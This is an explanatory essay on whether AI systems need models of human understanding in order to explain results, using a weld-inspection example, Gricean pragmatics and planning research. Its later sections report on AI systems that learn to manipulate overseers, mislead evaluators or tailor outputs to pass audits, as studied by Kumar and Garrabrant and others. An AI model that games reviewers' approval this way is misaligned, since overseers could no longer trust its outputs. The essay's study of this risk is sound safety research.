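# Whether explaining results to people requires a model of human understanding

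## What an explanation has to do, and what a system without a human model would lack

Most AI systems in wide use learn from text that people wrote, and they learn a great deal about people from it. Some researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping capable AI systems from doing harm, have proposed building domain-restricted systems instead, which would be very good at physics, mathematics or engineering but know little about how people think. People would still have to read what such a system produces, decide whether to believe it and act on it, and it is unclear whether a system can serve readers well while knowing next to nothing about them. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they mean different things by "knowing about people" and partly because they expect different things of an explanation.

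### Why anyone would build such a system

One early proposal is the "behaviorist genie" of Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A genie here is an advanced AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, describes a genie whose design keeps it from modelling minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. It could be very good with material objects and technology, but it would be poorly equipped to manipulate its programmers, and it would not simulate a person so closely that the simulation might suffer. It would also have more difficulty redesigning its own mind.

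The entry acknowledges that a genie that cannot think about minds will struggle to work out what people mean even by ordinary commands. It suggests a possible exception, which would give the genie a somewhat better model of what its programmers intend, though one too crude for manipulating them. Even this strict design may therefore include a small human model for interpreting instructions. A commenter on the entry doubted the whole idea, arguing that people would hardly accept so large a loss of usefulness for the sake of safety, and that if an AI turns dangerous once it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it anyway.

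Yudkowsky later returned to the theme in fiction, which readers reposted as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. It lists design principles for a limited AI, two of which concern explanation. "Behaviorism" forbids modelling other minds in accurate predictive detail. "Conceptual legibility" requires the system to think in concepts close to those of its operators, so that they can inspect its reasoning directly. Yudkowsky calls it obviously dangerous for a system to reason in ways no human can follow and then compose a message designed to put the operators' brains into a state defined as "understanding". On this view, explaining things to people is itself a hazard, at least when the system treats understanding as an effect to bring about.

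In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made a broader case for practical engineering work on safe AI that avoids human models. They wanted more of it because nearly all practical safety work at the time built human modelling into its basic set-up. They pointed out that a good psychological model of people lets a system infer which mistakes its overseers will make and which loopholes they will miss. It also makes bugs more harmful. If a programming error flips the sign of a system's objective, an objective about abstract puzzles does less damage than one about human preferences. They also argued that people's approval of an output is better evidence that it is good if the system had no way to tailor it to them.

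Kumar and Garrabrant's main illustration is an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. It gives people designs along with arguments, metrics and other evidence that the designs are sound, and people judge them together. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the designs and evidence more if the system had no human model. They do not explain how such a system would come to write arguments that people can follow, though the whole plan depends on it.

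Researchers have already restricted training data in this way for narrow subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical material from language models' training data token by token (a token is a word or part of one). In their largest models, this reduced medical ability about as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have, and filtering worked better as models grew. At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge, measured relative to chance, fell by a third, and the models kept their useful abilities. The law professor Martin Skladany, in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, proposes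 extending this filtering to knowledge of people through a legal ban on behavioural economics and neuroscience in training data.

Information about people is much harder to filter out than information about medicine, because facts about how people think turn up in nearly everything they write. Skladany grants that an AI might work out human weaknesses just from the way people communicate. Kumar and Garrabrant noted that even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever set it. They guessed that an AI trained in a virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Realistically, a domain-restricted system would still know a little about people, and how much it needs to know depends on the kind of knowledge its job requires.

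### What "human model" covers

Kumar and Garrabrant use the term "human model" for any model that an AI learns from expressions of human values (stated preferences, observed behaviour, approval) or from the processes that generate them, and also for models that imitate other parts of human thought or behaviour. They stress that such models capture the procedures people use to evaluate things, and that the results of these procedures can differ from what people would want on reflection. Their example is a model that accurately predicts whether people will say yes or no to a description of some outcome.

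For questions about explanation a slightly wider definition works better, since predicting that a reader will stumble over an unfamiliar symbol involves no values at all. In this wider sense a human model is any knowledge in a system, explicit or implicit, that lets it predict how people think, judge or behave. Four rather different things fit the definition:

- Habits of clear writing. A system that has learned from thousands of engineering reports will tend to define its symbols and put the conclusion near the top, whether or not it represents anyone who benefits.
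- General knowledge of readers, for example that engineers know what fatigue is and accountants mostly don't, or that many people take "unlikely" to mean "won't happen".
- A user model, which is a human model of one particular reader: what this person knows, wants and is likely to misread.
- A model of approval, which predicts what readers will accept, praise or sign off.

Ordinary chatbots already contain models of their users. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a display that shows people, in real time, a chatbot's internal representation of four of their attributes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives a small and rather contrived example in which a user mentions going to the gym and lifting heavy weights, the researchers make the model fill in the user's gender, and it answers "male". The example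 also shows that a user model can consist of stereotypes.

The claim that explanation requires a human model means something different for each item on that list. For writing habits, it is close to trivial, and a person who wants to keep human models out of AI can accept it without giving up much. For general knowledge of readers, it has real content, although much of that knowledge would fit in a style guide. For user models, the claim is a good deal stronger, and textbooks are evidence against its most sweeping form, since a good one explains calculus to strangers its author will never meet. For models of approval, the claim looks wrong as it stands, because a reader can understand an explanation and still hate it. Yet a system that learns from people's ratings acquires a model of what they approve of, and the warnings in *Thoughts on Human Models* fit that kind of model best. An argument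 that one of these is necessary, or dangerous, does not show that the others are.

Theory of mind is often confused with a human model. Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, defined it as imputing mental states to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because one can use them to predict behaviour. The term now means the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from these. A human model doesn't require this ability. *Chimpanzee minds* makes the point for apes: a chimpanzee that has seen enough threat displays may expect a charge after one, based on patterns of behaviour alone. A reporting system could likewise learn that managers tend to stop reading after the first page without attributing beliefs to them. It would need something closer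 to a theory of mind to notice that a particular manager wrongly believes the faulty part was replaced last year.

### A weld that will crack

An imagined case makes these distinctions clearer. A domain-restricted system inspects pressure vessels, the steel tanks that hold steam or compressed gas. It uses ultrasonic scans and the operating record to find a flaw in one weld, and calculates that the weld will crack through after about 600 more pressure cycles, or about four months at the present rate of use. It must report this to a plant engineer, a regulator and a manager.

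The engineer needs the position, size and direction of the flaw, the loads the system assumed, and enough of the calculation to redo it. A repair that ignores the cause may crack again, so the engineer also needs to know why this weld is failing when its neighbours are not.

The regulator needs a record in a set form. In Great Britain, *The Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000* require a "competent person" to write a report after each examination. It must state which parts were examined, their condition and the results, any repairs needed to prevent danger and the deadline for them, and the date after which the equipment may not be run without another examination. If the competent person believes the danger is imminent, they must send a written report to the plant's operator at once and to the enforcing authority within 14 days, and the operator must keep the equipment shut down until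 the repair is done. A system could fill in most of such a form with no idea who reads it, because the people who drafted the form had already worked out what its readers need. But the regulations leave the competent person to judge whether four months counts as "imminent".

The manager needs to know whether to shut the vessel down, by when, how certain the finding is, and what waiting would risk. The fracture mechanics won't help a manager who can't check them. The manager may also have reasons to hope the finding is wrong. HSE, Britain's safety regulator, allows for such motives in human inspection. Its *Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000 (PSSR)* advises that an in-house inspector should be independent of the operating side and have enough authority to stop the equipment.

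The system has to do four things to get the finding across. It has to produce readable output, in sentences or diagrams instead of a table of stress values. It has to choose the level of detail, which differs between the engineer and the manager. It has to anticipate misreadings. The figure of 600 cycles is a central estimate, but a manager could easily take it for a safe allowance and schedule the repair for cycle 590. The system also has to follow instructions. If the manager asks whether the plant can keep running until the spring shutdown, the literal answer may be yes, because a cracked vessel sometimes keeps running, but the manager was asking whether it is safe.

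A system might do some or all of these jobs and still fall short, because people can hold its output to three separate standards: whether they can read it, whether they have reason to trust it, and whether they can check it. The manager can read a one-line warning but cannot check it. The manager still has reason to trust it if the system's earlier forecasts matched what inspectors found when they cut the welds open. The engineer can check the calculation, given time, even if the report is very hard to read.

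### Results, proofs, explanations and accounts

A recent mathematical proof is an extreme case of output that people can check but cannot read. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its language, and no explanatory paper came with it. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library declared "full confidence" in the proof a day after its release. But the checks do not explain the proof, as *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) observes. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute,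 we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Mathematicians therefore have a result (the hypothesis is true) and a proof (a chain of steps that establishes it), but they lack an explanation, which would let a person grasp why it is true. Some would not call those steps a proof either. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be shareable and intelligible and must give people insight. This is partly a disagreement about the word "proof", but mathematicians do need to understand why a result is true, and the engineer has the same need when choosing a repair.

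An account of how the system reached its result is different from an explanation of the result. For the weld, the explanation might be that a nearby bracket stiffens the shell, so each pressure cycle strains the metal beside it. The account might be that a neural network matched the scan to a pattern in thousands of earlier scans and passed the match to a crack-growth program. Both can be true, but the account would help someone audit the system and would not help the engineer fix anything.

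*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of what social science offers the field, treats explanation as a way for an observer to understand the cause of a decision. It reserves "justification" for reasons why the decision is good, which need not describe the actual decision process. Justifications can mislead. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a medical system that supports its advice by citing the eminent physicians who contributed to it, which may persuade users without telling them anything about the system's strengths and limits. In law, the person affected may need more than an account of how the system works. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its case, holds that technical tools can uncover a system's inner workings, but that a human operator has to present the findings in a form the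 affected person can act on.

In that last arrangement, a person rather than the machine supplies the knowledge of readers. There are three positions on whether the machine needs any of this knowledge. The first is that explanation requires a model of the reader, because nobody can choose the right detail or prevent a misreading without predicting what the reader knows and how they will interpret the words. The second is that the system only needs to deliver its results in a form that people or programs can verify, and its users can manage the rest. The third is that the solver, the component that finds the results, needs no knowledge of people, because a separate interface model that has that knowledge can explain the results.

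## The case that explaining needs a model of the listener

People who think a system needs a model of its listener to explain anything usually begin with ordinary conversation. The psychologist Denis Hilton pointed out that the verb "explain" has three places, because someone explains something to someone. Tim Miller builds on this in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that a system that only shows a person the chain of causes behind a result has attributed causes but hasn't given an explanation, though the person may work one out from the chain. On this view, even a system with complete information about a cracked weld still has to explain it, and how it should do so depends on who is listening.

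### What listeners infer

Paul Grice, a British philosopher of language, described what listeners expect of speakers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* sets out, he thought that people in conversation usually cooperate, and that each of them contributes what the purpose of the exchange requires at that point. He divided this principle into four groups of maxims:

- Quality: say what is true, and don't say things you lack evidence for.
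- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes being brief and orderly and avoiding ambiguity.

Listeners expect speakers to follow these maxims, so they infer things that nobody has said. In one of Grice's examples, a driver mentions being low on gas and somebody answers that there is a station around the corner. The driver assumes the station is open, since otherwise the answer would be useless. Working out what speakers mean from their words, what they leave unsaid and their likely intention is called pragmatic inference.

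Quality is the only one of the four maxims that a system could satisfy while ignoring its listener. How much information is "required" depends on who needs it, and a term that is clear to a welder may be obscure to an accountant. The maxims also conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a speaker may have to choose between saying less than the listener wants and saying something without enough evidence. The inspection system would face this choice if its scans showed signs of a second crack but didn't confirm it, and a sensible choice would depend on what the engineer would do with that information.

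Saying too much can also mislead. In an experiment by the psychologists Tetlock and Boettger, which Miller describes, participants predicted the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When they were also given irrelevant facts about the student, they predicted better grades for the one who studied 3 hours and worse grades for the one who studied 31. Tetlock and Boettger thought participants had assumed the extra facts were relevant, as people do in conversation, and had moderated their predictions because those facts suggested neither good nor bad grades.

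### Choosing a few causes out of many

Any event has more causes than people want to hear. Hilton drew the causal chain for a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident and found more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant. People who explain such an event mention one or two causes. Miller concludes from research on how people choose them that explanations are contrastive, selective and social. Someone who asks why a thing happened wants to know why it happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the "foil". The explainer then selects a few causes relevant to this contrast, based on what they think the listener already believes.

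People rarely state the foil, and the right answer depends on it. If somebody asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if they expected her to leave it shut, but a bad one if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well. An explainer who doesn't know the foil could explain why she opened the door rather than not opening it, but the philosopher Peter Lipton argued that a full answer to that question has to give every cause.

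The right explanation for the cracking weld also depends on who is asking. An engineer who asks why it is cracking probably means "when its neighbours aren't", and needs to hear about the bracket that stiffens the shell beside it. A regulator may use the same words but mean "when it passed the last examination", and needs to hear how many pressure cycles it has been through since then. Both answers leave out the steel's composition, although the crack depends on that too.

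The listener's existing knowledge matters as much as the foil. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because of faulty seals and oxygen in the air, but nobody offers the oxygen as an explanation, since everyone knows it is there at every launch. Slugoski and colleagues tested this with a police report about George, a teenager charged with assault after a school fight. They told each participant that a partner already knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither, and asked the participant to tell the partner why George had done it. Participants chose causes they thought the partner hadn't heard about, so they explained the same assault differently depending on what the partner knew.

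Whether a sentence is an explanation can depend on what the listener already believes. "The water is hot because the central heating is on" is an explanation to someone who knows the water is hot, but an argument that the water is hot to someone who doubts it.

The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl made this idea precise. They represent a listener's knowledge as the set of situations the listener still considers possible, and an explanation as a fact that rules out enough of them to make the cause clear. A fact the listener already knows rules out none of them, so it doesn't explain anything, even if it is true and important. On this definition, a system with no estimate of the set can't distinguish a good explanation from a fact the listener already knows.

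Most of this evidence concerns how people explain things to one another, and people almost unavoidably have a theory of mind, so it doesn't show that a machine has to work the same way. Miller does conclude that a system which explains things in conversation needs a theory of mind, but the minimum he describes is only that the system keep track of what it has already explained. That record is a very simple user model, and it includes nothing about the listener's psychology.

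### The smallest correction that works

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions, developed a procedure for selecting what to explain. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) criticized earlier planners' explanations as a "soliloquy". Those explanations showed that a plan was right according to the planner's own model of the task, which is little help to a person with a different model. In the paper's method, the planner has both its own model and an estimate of the person's. A model here is a list of facts about the starting situation, the goal, and the cost, requirements and effects of every action.

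Suppose a plan is the best one in the planner's model, but another plan looks better in the person's model. An explanation is then a set of changes to the person's model, each of which brings it into agreement with the planner's model on one more point, so that the planner's plan comes closer to looking best. The explanation is complete if no other plan looks better afterwards, and minimally complete if no smaller set of changes would have achieved this. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) makes completeness part of the definition, so an update counts as an explanation only if it makes the robot's best plan the best in the person's model.

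Their example is a robot called Fetch, which must carry a block from one place to another. Fetch can topple over if it moves with its arm out and its torso raised, so it picks up the block, tucks in its arm (which also lowers its torso), moves, and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know Fetch can topple won't see why it tucks in its arm. The minimally complete explanation is one fact, that Fetch must tuck in its arm before moving. Fetch must also lower its torso before moving, but the person doesn't need to know this to see that the plan makes sense.

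Such a short explanation can fail when the person learns more. If they later hear that moving requires a crouch, but don't know that tucking lowers the torso, they will expect a separate crouching step and the plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second kind of explanation, the smallest one that would still hold after any further corrections to the person's model. For Fetch, it consists of two facts, that moving requires a crouch and that tucking produces one.

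In the weld example, a manager who wrongly believes that the faulty part was replaced last year only needs to be told that it is the original for the shutdown date to make sense. An engineer who already knows that, but has never noticed the bracket, needs to be told about the bracket instead. Without some estimate of what each of them believes, the system would have to give both people both facts, plus all the others they might be missing.

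Chakraborti and colleagues measured how much this selection shortens explanations in three standard planning problems. For each problem, they simulated a person by deleting random facts from the planner's model. In two of the problems, the two models had 10 differences, and explanations of 1 to 3 facts were enough. In the third, there were 5 differences and the explanations needed 4 or 5 facts, so selection barely shortened them. Selection was also slow. On one problem, the search took 18 seconds with 3 differences and almost two hours with 10.

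The method generously assumes that the planner already has the person's model and that the person can plan as well as the planner can. It also counts all facts as equally useful to the listener, but *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value some corrections more than others even when they are equivalent in theory. A system would need to know still more about its listener to choose among explanations of the same length.

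Everything in such an explanation has to agree with the planner's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this requirement, a planner could give explanations that are false according to its own model. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, would accept a looser standard for everyday use. They suggest that a service robot's explanation may do better to be plausible and acceptable to the user than to be true, although they require the true reasons for forensic work and legal compliance. If the aim is to get the listener to accept the plan, a model of the listener is useful whether or not the explanation is honest.

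### A true report that misleads

Model reconciliation concerns what a listener learns from the facts in a message. Grice observed that listeners also learn from what a message leaves out, and the rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, quantifies this inference. In the model, a listener reasons about a speaker, who reasons about how a simpler listener would interpret the words.

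Suppose that the inspection system has found cracks in a vessel. Before reading the report, the engineer thinks it equally likely that the vessel has cracks only or that it has cracks and corrosion. The report can say "cracks" or "cracks and corrosion", and it never says anything false. The engineer's reasoning has three steps:

1. A literal reader takes the words at face value. "Cracks" is true in both states, so this reader gives each of them probability 1/2. "Cracks and corrosion" is true in only one state, which therefore gets probability 1.
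2. A cooperative speaker chooses among true messages in proportion to the probability that the literal reader would then give to the actual state. If the vessel has cracks only, "cracks" is the only true message, so the speaker always uses it. If the vessel has both, the short message scores 1/2 and the long one scores 1. The speaker therefore says just "cracks" with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3, and gives the full message with probability 2/3.
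3. The engineer reads "cracks" and assumes that it came from such a speaker. By Bayes' rule, the probability of cracks only is (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3) = (1/2) / (2/3) = 3/4.

Now suppose the system always writes just "cracks", because its designers only asked it to report cracking. The message is then equally likely in both states, and the correct probability that the vessel has only cracks is (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/2. Out of 100 vessels with this report, the engineer expects to find corrosion in 25 but will find it in 50. The engineer's estimate is wrong even though every report was true and the engineer reasoned correctly from a reasonable assumption about the speaker.

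The exact figure of 3/4 depends on how cooperative the engineer thinks the speaker is, but the direction of the error doesn't. Let q be the probability, in the engineer's view, that the speaker would say just "cracks" about a vessel that is also corroded. The engineer then assigns probability 1 / (1 + q) to the vessel having cracks but no corrosion. This is 3/4 when q is 1/3, and it falls to the correct 1/2 only when q is 1, meaning the engineer expects no mention of corrosion whatever the scans found. To anticipate the error, the system or its designer has to know something about q, which is very general knowledge about readers and doesn't involve this engineer's personality or wishes.

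A system can also use such an estimate to decide which true things to say first. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (Persiani and Hellström, 2025), a robot estimates what a user believes about its goals, then reports the plan steps that would correct those beliefs the most. These steps tend to appear in the actual plan and in few of the alternatives. A warehouse robot would start with "I will grab a red circle" rather than "I will navigate to the central corridor" because, although it goes to the corridor first, that step fits almost any goal.

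### Whether people guard against false inferences

The speech act model would be a poor guide to what listeners expect if human explainers ignored what listeners infer from silence. *Empathy in Explanation* (Collins, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) used a medical setting where telling the whole truth could hurt to test whether explainers consider these inferences. Participants played a doctor whose patient has a few days to live and wants to know what caused the disease. The two possible causes were a virus and heavy drinking in youth. The doctor could tell the patient about either, both or neither, but could not lie.

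The scenarios varied in which causes were present and in whether the patient was at peace with past choices or insecure about them. Because the patient was dying and had given up alcohol long ago, the explanation couldn't change any future decision. Collins and colleagues recruited 125 people and discarded the answers of 25 who had misunderstood how the causes worked. About half of the participants said they had taken the patient's temperament into account. Collins and colleagues called this group "tactful" and the rest "candid". Candid participants told the patient about both possible causes 84% of the time, and tactful ones 57% of the time.

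Collins and colleagues then built a model of the doctor with three considerations: whether the illness now makes sense to the patient, whether the patient will reach a true conclusion about each possible cause, and how much regret the explanation will bring. The second covers what they call lying by omission, since a patient who hears only about the virus may wrongly conclude that drinking played no part. The modelled doctor is more likely to choose explanations that do better on the three considerations combined. The researchers removed considerations to see how much worse the model would fit the participants' choices, and repeated the whole experiment with milk in place of alcohol. The table gives r², the share of the variation in choices that each version accounts for.

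| Version of the model | Tactful, alcohol | Candid, alcohol | Tactful, milk | Candid, milk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three considerations | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Without regret | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Without the patient's conclusions about causes | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Without regret or those conclusions | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Without whether the illness makes sense | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

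Regret mattered to tactful participants when the subject was alcohol but hardly at all when it was milk. The patient's conclusions about the causes mattered in both experiments, especially to candid participants. Leaving those conclusions out reduced the fit for candid participants by well over a third. People seem to care about what a listener will wrongly infer from a true but partial answer, even when they ignore the listener's feelings.

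The evidence is limited because no patients took part. The experiments describe how people explain, but they don't show whether listeners end up better informed. The reduced models also didn't include a simple rule to tell the patient everything. Candid participants nearly always did this, so such a rule might predict much of their behaviour without modelling what the patient infers.

### Where the model of the listener would come from

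Collins and colleagues assume that people ask "why?" when something seems very improbable given their picture of the world, so the question is evidence of what that picture contains. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, relied on this for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that never stores a full model of the user. When a user asks why the robot can't grasp the "greenish cup", a language model matches the phrase to "green_mug" in the robot's database, finds that the robot hasn't located a green mug in the room, and tells the user so.

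In tests on a simulated version of the robot, the explanations were always right when an object was missing, and right 79% of the time when some condition for the action was unmet. Many of the errors came from the robot's own vocabulary. Its database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misinterpreted as an Ikea bag. Adding a dictionary of such terms raised the 79% to 92%. The robot works without an explicit user model partly because the language model already contains information about how people talk about cups, which a domain-restricted system would lack.

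The user can also supply the contrast. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes planners that treat a user's question as an extra constraint. If the manager asks why the plant can't run until the spring shutdown, the system can add "run until spring" to its problem, solve it again and show what would happen to the weld. The system doesn't have to guess which alternative the manager had in mind, and this considerably weakens the argument from contrast. This approach helps less with misreadings, because an engineer who wrongly believes that a vessel is free of corrosion has no reason to ask about it.

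*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems take the initiative instead. A language model would help a person understand it through an extended conversation, while building a model of what the person knows and misunderstands. The person would in turn build a better model of the AI. The AI is meant to be "proactive", so it might offer a clarification that nobody requested or suggest something to explore. In one imagined case, a chess program has found a strategic idea unknown to grandmasters. It would work out what a player already understands, set puzzles just beyond that level and introduce the new idea step by step. An experimenter could then test whether the teaching had worked by showing the player new positions and asking where the idea applies.

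Kim and colleagues argue that an AI needs a model of the person it is explaining something to. An AI that tries to explain but has no information about what its user wants or knows might use a great deal of computation to perfect a single answer. This could work for simple ideas, but they say that for harder ones the AI would have to rely on luck or verbosity. They also think that a system will probably have to simulate how listeners interpret its words, as in the rational speech act model.

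This argument is about efficiency, so it doesn't rule out a system that explains things at length without tailoring, as textbooks do. The paper reports no experiments, and trials of whether knowing a reader better improves explanations have had mixed results. For Kim and colleagues, a model of the user can also be very simple. An AI has one if it remembers that a user said they didn't know what gravitational waves are.

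They don't recommend the approach for everything. A conversation may miss important behaviour, particularly if the AI is deceptive, and they think methods that inspect a system's internals may suit high-stakes safety work better. The approach is also hard to evaluate, because each person's replies change the conversation and no two users get the same explanation.

### What a fixed convention can do

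A fixed rule would be a much simpler way to prevent the misreading in the weld report than a model of the engineer. The system could list every defect it finds, and its designers could tell readers that it does. It would then never write just "cracks" about a vessel in which it had found corrosion, so q in the formula above becomes 0, and an engineer who reads "cracks" can give "cracks and no corrosion" a probability of 1 / (1 + 0) = 1. The rule protects even engineers who have never heard of it. They will still give "cracks and no corrosion" a probability of 3/4 when it is certain, and may look for corrosion that isn't there, but that is less dangerous than overlooking corrosion that is.

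Some evidence suggests that people can adapt to a convention. Miller reports that in a follow-up to the experiments on David's grades, Tetlock and colleagues told some participants that the facts about David had been picked at random. The irrelevant facts then stopped affecting those participants' predictions. Once they knew how the facts had been selected, they no longer treated each one as something a cooperative speaker had thought worth mentioning.

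The rule covers only defects that the system found. If its scans miss corrosion in one corroded vessel out of five, q is 1/5 and the correct probability of cracks only is 1 / (1 + 1/5) = 5/6. A reader who assumes the list is complete will be too confident. The designers can also fix this by having the report state what the system looked for and how often it misses each kind of defect. But somebody has to foresee that readers will treat "none found" as "none present". With a convention, the people who write the rules hold this knowledge of readers, as a designer of domain-restricted systems would want.

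Listing everything also works better for defects than for causes. A vessel has a handful of defects, while even the short story about a car accident had 30 causes, and a rule to list every cause would bury the bracket among facts about steel. The planning experiments by Chakraborti and colleagues make listing everything look more practical than it is, because "everything" there meant only the differences between the planner's model and the person's. A planner with no estimate of the person's model couldn't identify those differences and would have to describe its entire model.

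Conventions are weakest where meaning depends on the situation. *Conversational Implicature*, an encyclopedia entry, separates inferences that usually go with a particular word, such as the suggestion in "and" that one thing happened before another, from those that depend heavily on context. A style guide can deal with the first kind because its writers know the words in advance, but they can't know every question a manager will ask or what an answer will suggest to that manager. A manager who asks whether the plant can keep running until spring, and gets a complete and accurate list of defects, still has no answer and may well take the absence of a warning as a yes. Moore and Paris, who built an early system for explaining things in dialogue, rejected fixed templates for a related reason: a template gives the system no way to recover when the listener misunderstands.

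## The case for doing without: outputs that can be judged independently

A system that can't predict its readers will sometimes confuse them, but it also can't tailor its results to win their approval. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant treat the second point as a reason to build such systems. People who inspect a result want their judgement to be an independent check on it, and that check is weaker if the system has already learned how they judge.

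### What approval is worth as evidence

In the essay's main example, an AI is designing a new city's transit system, and people aren't certain that it is safe. They first run it in a sealed-off environment on data about an invented city, and then on data about stranger ones. The designs and the evidence that comes with them look reasonable. People now have to decide whether to run the AI on the real city and build what it proposes.

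Kumar and Garrabrant think the decision should depend partly on whether the AI has a human model. If it has one, a design may look good because it is good or because it suits the people judging it, and those people can't easily tell which. They compare this to an exam. If a student has studied the subject, their mark is a fairly good measure of what they know. If they have studied past papers instead, their mark measures skill at passing exams, and the higher it is, the less it reveals about their knowledge of the subject.

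An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 candidate designs, of which 100 are good, and 90 of the good ones look good to people. If the AI has no model of what people approve of, perhaps 5% of the 900 bad designs, or 45, look good by accident. Then 90 of the 135 designs that look good are good, or about 67%. Now suppose the AI has learned what looks good to people, and half of its bad designs look good. Then 540 designs look good, still with 90 good ones among them, and the share falls to about 17%.

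In general, if b is the share of bad designs that look good, Bayes' rule gives

P(good, given that it looks good) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × b) = 0.1 / (0.1 + b).

Kumar and Garrabrant expect b to rise because a bad design that looks good may be easier to produce than a good one, so a system that aims for approval will often produce the bad one. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about AI agents that carry out safety research. They expect training on human feedback to concentrate the agents' errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. In some experiments, models have learned to mislead their evaluators.

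The invented numbers assume that 10% of designs are good whether or not the AI has a human model, which favours Kumar and Garrabrant. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that losing an independent audit matters far less than getting the system right in the first place. By the same formula, if half of the bad designs look good, about 53% of all designs would have to be good before a good-looking one was as trustworthy as in the first case. Shah's objection therefore holds only if human models, or the training methods that produce them, improve the designs a great deal.

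### Rejected designs

Avoiding human models doesn't make the audit fully independent, as Kumar and Garrabrant concede. If people see a flaw in a design, they will reject it, debug the system and try again. The system learns nothing about people from this, but the overall process favours designs that fool them, because the search ends when people no longer see a flaw.

Suppose a hidden fault makes every design bad, but 5% of the designs look good anyway. If debugging never affects the fault and each attempt is independent, people will more likely than not have accepted a bad design by the 14th attempt. If half of the bad designs looked good, the chance would be 50% on the first attempt. Kumar and Garrabrant consider the debugging problem the less worrying of the two, because selection by people is weaker and happens less often than optimization inside the system.

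Research on how developers test AI systems gives this some support. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, reviewed 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving, meaning that the systems' improvements help them improve further. They count an audit as independent only if nobody has used its tasks to choose between versions of the system and its grader doesn't share the systematic errors of the judge that guided development. Only 60% of the studies reported a test that met the first condition. Reusing a test this way makes it less reliable, but they note that studies of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and of competitions on the website Kaggle found less damage than worst-case theory predicts.

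The transit audit could meet the first condition if people tested the AI on a city that played no part in its development. An AI that learned from human approval would still fail the second condition, because its auditors would share many blind spots with the people whose approval it learned from.

### Whether people could allow only harmless human models

Only some kinds of knowledge about people make it easier to get a bad output past its reviewers. A transit designer needs to know how far passengers will walk to a stop, but this does little to help a bad design win the planners' approval. It would help much more to know that the planners never read the cost appendix.

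Kumar and Garrabrant describe the problem more broadly, as mutual information between the system's outputs and human judgement, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Shah pointed out that a system whose designs suit people must have some information about what people want, so any human audit that a design could be expected to pass already presupposes a little mutual information. Garrabrant later said that he hadn't meant mutual information as the actual test of whether a system models people. It does no harm if designs and reviewers agree because both reflect what makes transit good, but it does if reviewers like bad designs.

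In a recorded conversation with Shah in February 2021, Garrabrant explained why he was pessimistic about distinctions like letting a system learn about passengers but not about planners. He thought that with perhaps 20 years of work, researchers might be able to look inside a very capable system and tell whether it was thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether it was using its knowledge of people to manipulate its overseers or to work with them as intended. He would therefore exclude all thinking about people, harmless or not, a boundary that inspectors might be able to enforce. By then this was his strongest reason for avoiding human models, and he noted that it was missing from the 2019 essay.

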